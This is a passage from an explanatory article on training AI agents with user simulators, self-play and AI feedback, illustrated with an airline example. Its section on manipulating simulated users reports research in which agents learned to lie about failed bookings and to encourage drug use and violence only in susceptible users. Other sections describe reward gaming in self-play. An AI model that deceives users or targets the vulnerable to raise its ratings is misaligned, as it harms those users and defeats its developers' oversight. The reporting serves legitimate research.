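In the human test, 283 paid participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side. For at least five turns, they chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from it. The assistant trained against the basic role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the assistant trained against the role-player. Participants often found the simulator-trained assistant's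 writing more personal and more attentive to context, but some preferred the other assistants for short or strictly formatted text.

Automatic tests covered all four simulators. WildBench consists of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist of about eleven requirements. The researchers also paired every assistant with simulators that it had not met in training, including one fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations:

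| Assistant's training partner | WildBench requirements met | Judges' score with the basic role-player | Judges' score with the unfamiliar fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with a real first message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-player with random traits | 57.7% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

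The assistant trained with the basic role-player does almost as well as the best assistant when tested with that role-player, but falls nearly ten points behind with the unfamiliar simulator. In a related comparison, the gap between assistants trained with a role-player and those trained with the fine-tuned simulator widened as conversations went on, much as an imitator's errors grow in situations it has never practised. Earlier work often tested assistants only with the simulator they were trained with, so it could not detect this problem.

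Suh and colleagues found no significant improvement when they replaced the model behind the random-trait version with the newer, stronger Qwen3. The trained assistants met 57.5% of the requirements with the 14-billion-parameter model and 59.2% with the 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 57.7% before. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the figure from 60.7% to 61.5% to 64.8%. The researchers suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more typical of real users, while a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users better.

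This is the best evidence so far that the choice of simulator affects people who later use the assistant, but it has two important gaps. WildBench and the unfamiliar simulator both come from WildChat, which also supplied the fine-tuned simulator's training data, so those tests favour the fine-tuned simulator. The human study avoids that problem, but it compared the fine-tuned simulator only with the basic role-player, the weakest of the three, so nobody knows whether people would notice a difference between the fine-tuned simulator's assistant and one trained against varied personas. The benefit also depended on the task. Compared with the basic role-player, the fine-tuned simulator raised WildBench results by 12.9 points in creative writing but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

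A smaller experiment found much less benefit from fine-tuning the simulator. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with 4-billion-parameter simulators. The untrained assistant met 28.8% of WildBench's requirements. With an external judge providing the reward, it reached 39.8% after training against a role-player and between 40.6% and 41.1% after training against fine-tuned simulators. Training against the role-player was therefore enough to produce nearly all of the gain. Every conversation began with a real user's message, which may have reduced the role-player's disadvantage, and the simulators may have been too small to show the benefit of fine-tuning. The researchers did not test the assistants with people.

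### Comparing simulators with people

A simulator's resemblance to people is easier to measure than its effect on training. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people across 165 tasks. Each participant played a customer by following a written instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent was always GPT-5.2. In March 2026 the researchers compared the results with those of 31 simulators.

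Their similarity score averages six components, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Four describe behaviour, namely style, the amount of information per message, clarification, and reactions when things go wrong. Another compares how often the agent succeeds, and the last compares the ratings that people and models give it. For a behavioural feature that occurs at rate M in the simulator and H in people, the score is

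100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it was. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. When the researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic with a persona prompt based on their findings, some features moved closer to human behaviour, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

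In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An airline that trains its agent only against such simulators could serve some passengers worse, and the agent's average scores might not show it.

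### Similarity and usefulness

UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the similarity measure used by Zhou and colleagues. This seems to conflict with the training experiment by Suh and colleagues, where a simulator fine-tuned on the same kind of WildChat data produced the best assistant. The two simulators are different models, and the one Suh and colleagues used was larger. But size alone can't explain UserLM-8B's low score, because an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model with a role-playing prompt scored 69.5.

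The difference in task explains more of UserLM-8B's poor results on τ-bench. WildChat users mostly write to a chatbot about their own work, and UserLM-8B learned to follow a vague summary of what the user wants. A τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed brief with names, order numbers and conditions. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and it used nearly twice as many identifiers per message as people did. The agent failed more often with UserLM-8B than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the model's trouble following complex instructions. Suh and colleagues themselves warn that a simulator trained on WildChat may be a poor fit for τ-bench.

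In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested some of the same simulators on WildChat's coding and writing tasks. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and the researchers compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. A gap of zero would mean the two distributions were identical.

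| Simulator | Similarity on τ-bench (higher is closer) | Gap in coding (lower is closer) | Gap in writing (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 92.7 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Best general-purpose model on each measure | 76.0 | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| HumanLM-opinion, also fine-tuned | 46.9 | 0.247 | 0.531 |

On writing tasks, UserLM-8B came closer to real users than any other simulator, but it had an advantage because its training data overlaps with the test conversations. Mehri and colleagues report no such overlap for HumanLM-opinion, which nearly matched the best model on coding despite its very low score on τ-bench. How closely a simulator resembles people therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the measure. These results also weaken the claim that better assistants make worse simulated users. The general-purpose models closest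 to real users were the highly capable GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although larger models were closer in only some model families.

The human side of the τ-bench comparison has limits too. Paid participants playing assigned customers have no real trip or refund at stake, so they may give in sooner than real passengers would. They also have the brief in front of them and may supply details that a real passenger would have to look up. A simulator that matched them perfectly would be imitating people playing customers, who may behave differently from real ones. The participants in the training study were also paid, but they chose their topics and judged the replies, and nobody used their messages as the model of a typical user.

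Even a valid similarity score does not measure how useful a simulator is. It counts politeness in the same way as information, although in the rebooking example only the information changes what the agent learns. It also compares averages, so a simulator could state every detail at the right overall rate and still respond wrongly to a particular question. The response can depend heavily on what the assistant says. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) reports that one simulator completed 62.8% of its workflows when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated what it had just tried. The repetition served as the simulator's memory, and an agent trained with that simulator could learn to repeat itself to all users.

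Researchers now judge user simulators by several separate standards. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a simulator supports correct comparisons between agents, whether a population of simulated users behaves like the real population, and whether each simulated user matches the person it represents. *UserProxyBench* measures whether the simulator keeps to its brief, which it treats as separate from realism. A simulated customer who forgets her booking reference may be realistic, but if the reference is in her brief and the task depends on it, forgetting it makes the agent's reward unfair.

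The most relevant test of a simulator used for training is how well the finished agent does with people. Similarity tests are easier to run and can help identify what to fix in the simulator. The evidence for fine-tuned simulators comes from open-ended chat, and the evidence against UserLM-8B comes from customer service, so the airline can't assume that either result applies to its own case. Fine-tuning a simulator on its own customers' messages looks like the most promising option, but neither study tested it.

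### Manipulating simulated users

A simulated user can also supply the reward, and then the agent can get more reward by influencing the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using models that are now old. They had one model play users who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on the rated conversations.

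In one set of conversations, the agent tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The user tended to give a bad rating when the agent mentioned the error, so the agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

The agent learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad advice. Giving everyone bad advice would have earned it poor ratings from the other 98%, but the users' background descriptions contained clues about who was susceptible, so the agent could target those users and give everyone else sensible advice. The model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no change on standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

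The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. When another model removed conversations it considered harmful, the agent stopped lying about the booking but tried to talk users out of travelling instead.

The researchers designed the simulated users to be susceptible, so the experiment doesn't show how common such people are or how often a deployed model would exploit them. It does show that the incentive can produce this behaviour in a model that started with safety training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that showed a milder form of the behaviour, flattering its users. The company later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Research has since looked at causes beyond direct user ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies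 Sycophancy* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback more generally, and *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) links sycophancy to training for a warm manner.

More realistic simulators will not remove the incentive to deceive. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues train their simulator to write down a private reaction and a rating from 1 to 5 before each message. Using that rating as the reward, instead of an external judge, cut the computation for training by more than half and gave slightly better results. The simulator's ratings are more lifelike because it judges only what a user could observe. But a passenger can't observe that a booking has failed, so a realistic simulator would give the highest rating to an agent that lied about it.

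The airline can avoid this by having a checker inspect the booking, but checkers have drawbacks too. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people said that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench had marked as failures were successful. Some had probably missed an error in the database, and others may have received a reasonable solution that the checker did not recognise. A developer can combine the checker's result with user satisfaction, as long as high satisfaction cannot offset a false statement about the booking.

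### The case for simulators

The manipulation experiment shows one reason to use simulated users. Williams and colleagues could not easily have run it on people, because it would have repeatedly exposed them to an agent that was learning to encourage drug use. Even in ordinary training, an unfinished agent makes mistakes that no airline would want its passengers to experience.

Scale is the other main reason. If the airline trains on 10,000 cases with eight attempts at each and five passenger messages per attempt, it needs 400,000 messages for one pass. If each takes 30 seconds to write, people would spend more than 3,300 hours writing them, and they would have to be available whenever the agent finished a reply.

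Some assistants trained with simulators have also done well with people. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method that uses a simulated user to continue a conversation for several turns after a possible reply. The method rewards the assistant according to how the conversation develops, so a clarifying question can earn a reward even if it only helps later. In a study with 201 participants, the method raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4%. Its simulator was a prompted role-player, the type that produced no measurable benefit for people in the experiment by Suh and colleagues. The two studies used different assistants and rewards, so a role-player may be adequate when the reward targets a behaviour that the role-player can respond to properly, such as asking a useful question.

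*UserRL* (2025) provides eight environments in which agents practise with simulated users. The agents first needed some fine-tuning on example conversations. Scoring whole conversations worked better than distinguishing finely between turns. The trained agents worked well with other simulators and, in some evaluations, with real people.

Developers can reduce the remaining gap without replacing simulators. Mehri and colleagues found that a mixture of two simulators that behave differently resembled real users more closely than either did alone. Suh and colleagues propose starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, so that the simulator has less time to drift. But the agent may then never see how asking a question helps later in the conversation. They also suggest collecting new human conversations as the agent changes, because a simulator trained on replies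 from older assistants can behave oddly when paired with a newer one.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then testing them with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same. In the rebooking example, this would catch the error quickly. The agent that never asks would put about 20 of 50 real passengers on the wrong flight, while the simulator predicts two or three.

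## Self-play

The airline doesn't need a second model to play its passengers. A copy of the agent can do it, and training can then improve one model in both roles. Self-play is training in which the model in training, or a copy of it, fills more than one role in an interaction. Researchers use the word for four quite different practices:

| Practice | Who fills the roles | Whose weights change | What decides the result |
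|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive game | The model plays both sides | The model's | The rules of the game |
| Proposer and solver | The model, or two models from the same base, set problems and solve them | Those of both roles | A checker, or agreement among the solver's answers |
| Telling human answers from the model's own | The current model and its previous version | The current model's | A set of reference answers |
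| Open conversation | Two copies talk to each other | Nobody's | Nothing |

The models in the last case don't learn, so it is self-play only in a loose sense, but developers can train another model on the transcripts.

Practice with a frozen copy of the agent is harder to classify. The two start out equal, but as the agent improves, the copy becomes a fixed partner, much like a simulated user, and the agent can learn to exploit its particular weaknesses. If developers keep replacing the copy with newer versions, the partner also improves, but with a delay. It makes sense to call training with regularly updated copies self-play, and training with a single frozen copy practice against a fixed opponent.

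### Go

Self-play is best known from games, especially Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won all 100 games it played against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

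At each move, the program searched ahead through continuations, guided by its neural network. The search usually found better moves than the network alone would have picked, so the network was trained to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. The improved network then made later searches stronger. The best version so far played the training games, and DeepMind replaced it only when a newer one won at least 55% of 400 test games.

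The rules of Go determine who has won, so training doesn't rely on a judge that could be fooled or an answer key that could be wrong. The opponent also improves with the learner, which keeps the games close. If the learner wins with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), a rough measure of how much the learner can gain from each game. The variance is 0.25 when the learner wins half its games and about 0.05 when it wins 95% of them.

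*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) points out another advantage of rules. In Go, a player can generally make the game hard for an opponent only by finding a strategically demanding position, whereas a question in ordinary language can be hard for a model simply because it is ambiguous.

### The guarantee in zero-sum games

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose it is also symmetric, as Go is when the players draw lots for colour. Write u(y, x) for the average payoff to a player with strategy y against one with strategy x. Two copies with the same strategy must earn the same, and their payoffs must add up to zero, so u(x, x) = 0. Now suppose self-play has reached a point where neither copy can gain by changing its strategy. Then for every strategy y

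u(y, x) ≤ u(x, x) = 0

No opponent can beat x on average, even one it has never played. A program that has played only itself can therefore be ready to play a human champion.

But training may never reach that point. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains to beat its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It is easy to beat at any given moment, even though its average play over many rounds, one third of each move, is unbeatable. Developers therefore often train a learner against a mixture of its past versions.

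Self-play can leave gaps in what a program learns about a large game such as Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a very strong program that had learned mainly through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. It won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, probably in positions that self-play had seldom produced.

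### Cooperation and private conventions

The guarantee fails when players share an interest. Suppose two copies of a model drive towards each other, and each earns 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they crash. If one copy drives on the left with probability p, its partner earns p on average by choosing left and 1 − p by choosing right. At p = 0.51, left is slightly better, so training pushes p up, which makes left better still. Both copies end up on the left, where they earn 1 every time and neither can gain by switching sides.

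Agents that have learned through self-play to drive on the left crash every time they meet people who drive on the right. Before training, they would have crashed only 51% of the time. More self-play would not have helped, because it could only strengthen the habit.

Language depends on conventions of this kind. Lewis and colleagues ran into the problem in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), in which two agents negotiated in English over books, hats and balls. The researchers first trained a model on 5,808 human negotiations, then used reinforcement learning to make it bargain for more points. When they updated both agents, the messages drifted away from human language because the reward depended only on the deal. They solved this by updating only one agent and freezing its partner, which still imitated people. This kept the conversation in English, but by the test above, it turned self-play into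 practice against a fixed opponent that could no longer become more challenging.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu and colleagues found that agents from a leading self-play method scored about 24 points out of 25 when paired with themselves, but under 3 with agents from separate runs of the same method. Such an agent averaged about 9 with people. Hu and colleagues then randomly relabelled the card colours for each copy during training, so that a hint about red could not acquire a secret meaning. The resulting agent averaged about 16 with people.

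In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents to play the board game Diplomacy without any human data. Self-play alone produced superhuman results in a two-player, zero-sum version. But in the full game, where seven players compete but need allies, the agent's strategy was incompatible with that of agents that had learned from human games. Meta's Cicero (2022) played the full game with written negotiation and planned its moves under a penalty for straying from a model of human play. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

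The airline would run the same risk as Lewis and colleagues if it rewarded two copies of its agent, one playing the passenger, for completing the right refund. The copies could develop a code for booking details that works every time in training but that no passenger would understand.

### SPIN

Self-Play Fine-Tuning, or SPIN, builds the human reference into the training itself. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2024. For each prompt they took a reference answer y, which in principle a person wrote, and had the model's previous version write another answer, y′. The current model then trained to separate the two:

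loss = log(1 + e^(−λΔ))

Δ = log [p(y) / p_old(y)] − log [p(y′) / p_old(y′)]

Here p is the current model's probability, p_old is the previous version's, and λ sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the current model gives the reference answer a higher probability than the previous version did, and gives the previous version's own answer a lower one. The current model then becomes the previous version for the next round.

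SPIN stops improving a model once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the reference answers, because there is then no difference between them to train on. It can't take the model beyond those references, so it is closer to a thorough form of imitation than to AlphaGo Zero's self-play in Go, which had no such limit.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The reference answers came from UltraChat, a dataset that ChatGPT wrote, so the training was partly distillation from a stronger model rather than learning only from human text and the model's own output.

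### Absolute Zero

DeepSeek already rewards a model for writing tasks that are difficult and correct. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave the jobs of writing tasks and solving them to the same model, and used Python as the referee. One round works as follows:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, usually a short program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. The task is valid only if the program finishes without an error, avoids certain sensitive packages and gives the same output twice.
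3. The model solves one of three puzzles. It predicts the output from the program and input, finds an input that leads to a given output, or writes a program that fits some examples.
4. Python checks the answer, and training updates the model in both roles.

A program that sorts a list and removes duplicates turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. If the solver is given that output and suggests [1, 3] as the input, Python accepts that too, because the program gives the right output for it.

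The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, before penalties for bad formatting. If s is the share of its attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

Between those extremes, the proposer's reward and the solver's average reward add up to 1, so the two roles compete directly. If this were true for every task, the proposer would do best by setting impossible ones. Giving the proposer zero for unsolved tasks prevents this, but it also means the game is not zero-sum, so the guarantee from Go does not apply.

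Training began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average on nine tests of coding and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-curated problems scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 of them. The larger gain was in mathematics, from 23.9 to 39.1, even though every practice task was about code. Bigger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from curated problems.

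"Zero" refers to the training problems. Self-play started from base models already trained on an enormous amount of human text and code.

### R-Zero

Mathematical questions in ordinary language have no Python to referee them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the solver's own answers take its place. The proposer and the solver are separate models that start from the same base and train in turns. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns

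1 − 2 |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. Leaving that penalty aside, the two papers' formulas give these rewards:

| Measured share | Absolute Zero (share of correct answers) | R-Zero (share that match the most common answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Absolute Zero favours the hardest tasks that the solver can still manage, while R-Zero favours questions that the solver answers correctly half the time. Huang and colleagues justify R-Zero's choice with a result that relates the solver's potential for learning to p(1 − p), where p is its probability of answering correctly. This quantity is largest when p is one half.

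The gap is smaller in practice than in the table. With eight attempts, a task with a true solve rate of 1/8 goes unsolved 34% of the time, and in Absolute Zero its proposer then gets no reward. The expected reward at a true solve rate s is 1 − s − (1 − s)⁸, which is 0.53 at s = 1/8, 0.50 at s = 1/2, and highest near s = 0.26.

The more serious difference is that R-Zero measures agreement rather than correctness. Suppose only one of eight answers is correct. If the other seven all make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the answer key, p is 7/8, and the question looks easy. If four share a mistake and the rest differ, the shared mistake still becomes the answer key, but p is 1/2 and the proposer earns the maximum reward.

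Huang and colleagues treated GPT-4o's answers as correct and found that 79% of the solver's majority answers matched them in the first round and 63% in the third. Harder questions made the majority less reliable, but the solver still improved for a while. In the paper's main comparison, the average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.9 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 48.6 to 53.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Much of this gain did not depend on training the proposer, since the 8-billion-parameter model reached 52.1 with an untrained one.

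Longer training then undid some of the gain. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. Wrong answer keys can't fully explain the decline, because the small model began to decline when about 71% of its keys were right, while the larger one was still improving at 49%. Results were worse when one model played both roles. Its score fell after the first round, and its answer keys were less accurate throughout. Absolute Zero also uses a single model, but Python supplies the answers, so the solver's errors can't end up in the key.

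### From games to mathematics

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, tested whether skill at games with a clear winner carries over to other reasoning. One model played both sides of noughts and crosses, three-card Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. If the first player in a game usually wins, a win from that position is weak evidence of good play, so the researchers compared each result with the average for that game and position. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning before it moved.

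The researchers measured how average scores on eight reasoning tests changed. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on 25,000 games played by a larger Qwen model.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuned on expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |

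Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, a gain of about nine points. The training probably led the model to use methods it had already seen in pretraining, such as working through a problem case by case. The game has only three cards, so it is unlikely to have taught enough new mathematics to explain the gain. Liu and colleagues found case-by-case reasoning in 72% of game transcripts late in training and in 71% of the model's solutions to mathematics problems. Expected-value calculations, which poker rewards directly, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

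The model's reasoning improved more with self-play than with training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, even though its win rate against that opponent rose from 0 to 62.5%. In self-play, it won between 50% and 52% of games against a copy of itself from 16 training steps earlier. A model that had stopped learning would also win half its games, so the reasoning tests are better evidence of progress than the self-play win rate.

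### Gains from random rewards

A 2025 result complicates any claim about what self-play teaches. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards unrelated to whether the answer was right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute that followed, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the standard MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

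Random rewards shouldn't teach a model anything, because those above and below the average cancel out in the long run. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping can act unevenly and strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of computer code. Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that such training triggers recall of memorised answers. A third group argues that clipping is too weak to explain the effect and reports gains in other model families too.

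The prompt also affects the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are so sensitive to formatting that changing the instruction can substantially shift their starting score, so part of a gain may come from learning the expected format. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the outcome differed greatly depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. On this account, the instruction brings out useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

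All of this weakens the evidence from self-play, which relies heavily on Qwen models and older mathematics tests. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, an exam held after the release of Qwen2.5. Absolute Zero's coding model improved from 3.3% to 10% on that exam, but this is a change from one correct answer to three out of 30.

SPIRAL provides the best evidence that self-play does more than bring out ability a model already had. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not improve reasoning, and Octothinker, which descends from Llama, gained eight points. However, good play still wins more often against random moves, so the random opponent did not make the reward random. Running the same games with random rewards would be a fairer test. Until someone makes that comparison for each method, the safest interpretation is that self-play reliably improves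 scores on these models, but an unknown part of the improvement comes from ability they already had. Llama's small gains under both Absolute Zero and SPIRAL are consistent with this.

### Plateaus and narrowing tasks

Absolute Zero's checks on new tasks turn out to matter more than its reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, had a model write small Python programs and predict their output, with and without a gate that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The untrained model was right about 14% of the time:

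| Solver's reward | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches Python's output | 71% | Under 1% |
| Agrees with the solver's other answers | 67% | Under 1% |

Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output changed between runs, and even a correct reward produced no useful learning. When the reward was for agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Ambiguous tasks earned higher rewards than clean ones because agreement on them was easier to reach, so bad tasks stayed in the training signal.

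When the gate let through only 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the separate test did not fall until the gate let through a much larger share, so a developer watching only that test would have noticed the problem late.

In the paper's simpler artificial language, where every program has exactly one output, solvers with a correct reward stayed near their starting level without any gate, while those rewarded for agreement still declined. On Python, the gate therefore guards against decline under both rewards, and a cleaner environment can replace it only when the reward is correct.

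Checking solutions, even perfectly, does not show whether a task is worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked with mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver succeeded, and over a long run the proposer drifted towards contrived statements. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". Freezing the proposer did not help, because the solver soon learned all it could from a fixed range of problems.

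To address this, they tied each new problem to an unsolved one from a set of 3,323 and had a third copy of the model score it for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more of the set than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each problem. The smaller model had practised on those very problems, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models' general ability. In a fairer comparison, the researchers estimated that the new method would eventually solve about 7% more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. The method needed human help, since most of the target problems came from existing mathematics collections and the researchers refined the scoring instructions by reading the model's output.

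R-Zero's proposer loses variety even faster. In experiments by Dineen and colleagues, almost all of the loss happened between the first and second rounds, and the usual measures of repeated wording did not detect it. After five rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 39.4 on average, compared with 38.9 before any training. When the researchers blocked a random quarter of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch to keep it from settling on a fixed template, the score rose to 43.8. The same treatment made a 4-billion-parameter model slightly worse, and a milder version improved its score by only one point.

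*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why R-Zero's penalty for repetition fails. The penalty compares wording within one batch, so the proposer can repeat an old question in a later round, or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. R-Diverse translates each question into a short program for solving it and penalises programs that resemble any from earlier rounds. With this change, Qwen3-4B-Base kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6 on mathematics, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero.

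These repairs all come from mathematics and code. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) discusses tasks without a checker and describes the same narrowing, along with a more basic difficulty. If nobody can measure whether the solver has succeeded, the proposer gets no signal about how hard its tasks are, and they may swing between trivial and too hard to solve. The airline could use self-play for refund calculations, which a program can verify, but it would have much less reason to trust the results if the agent invented and resolved its own disputes about whether a passenger deserves an exception.

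### Models in conversation with themselves

In 2023, researchers began using dialogue between copies of a model as a source of data. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues gave two copies of ChatGPT complementary roles, such as a stock trader who wants a trading program and a programmer who writes it. They used fifty roles on each side and ten tasks per pair, which produced 25,000 conversations. The copies sometimes swapped roles, repeated each other's instructions, promised work without doing it, or kept thanking each other and saying goodbye indefinitely. For UltraChat, Ding and colleagues had one copy of ChatGPT act as the user and another as the assistant, and collected about 1.5 million conversations.

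Neither project trained ChatGPT itself. Developers used the conversations to fine-tune other models, so the training step was distillation. The conversations also had no outside result, such as a won game or a correct refund, to correct the copies when they strayed from the task.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) shows how far conversations between models can wander. Researchers let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In at least 90% of them, the copies turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. Many went on to mutual gratitude and spiritual themes, and some ended in emojis or near-empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained for it.

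These were finished models and nobody updated their weights during the conversations, so the observation does not show what self-play training would do to Claude. A plausible explanation for the drift is that each reply becomes the other copy's prompt, so a slight shared leaning towards a theme can grow with every turn, whereas a human partner would sooner or later change the subject. Assigning a task reduces the drift, but in separate tests that gave the models specific tasks or roles, about 13% of the conversations still reached the same state within 50 turns.

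## AI feedback

AI feedback is the use of a language model's judgments as a training signal. A model can give an opinion on questions that no program can check, such as whether an airline passenger deserves an exception to the refund rules. The judgment is synthetic, but the text being judged may be written entirely by people. For example, a model might rank emails written by the airline's employees, and developers might then fine-tune an agent on the best ones.

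A judge model evaluates the whole reply much as a person would, unlike a checker, or a teacher model that scores each token. A higher score can therefore mean that the reply is better or only that it makes a better impression.

### Preferences, scores, rubrics and critiques

Judges give feedback in four main forms:

| Form | What the judge might write about a refund reply | What developers do with it |
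|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Reply B is better than reply A | Fit a reward model to many such choices |
| Numerical score | 7 out of 10 | Use the number as the reward |
| Rubric | Right amount: yes. Reason given: no. Polite: yes. | Add up the weighted items to get the reward |
| Written critique | The reply never explains why the passenger is due the money | Have a model revise the reply, then train on the revision |

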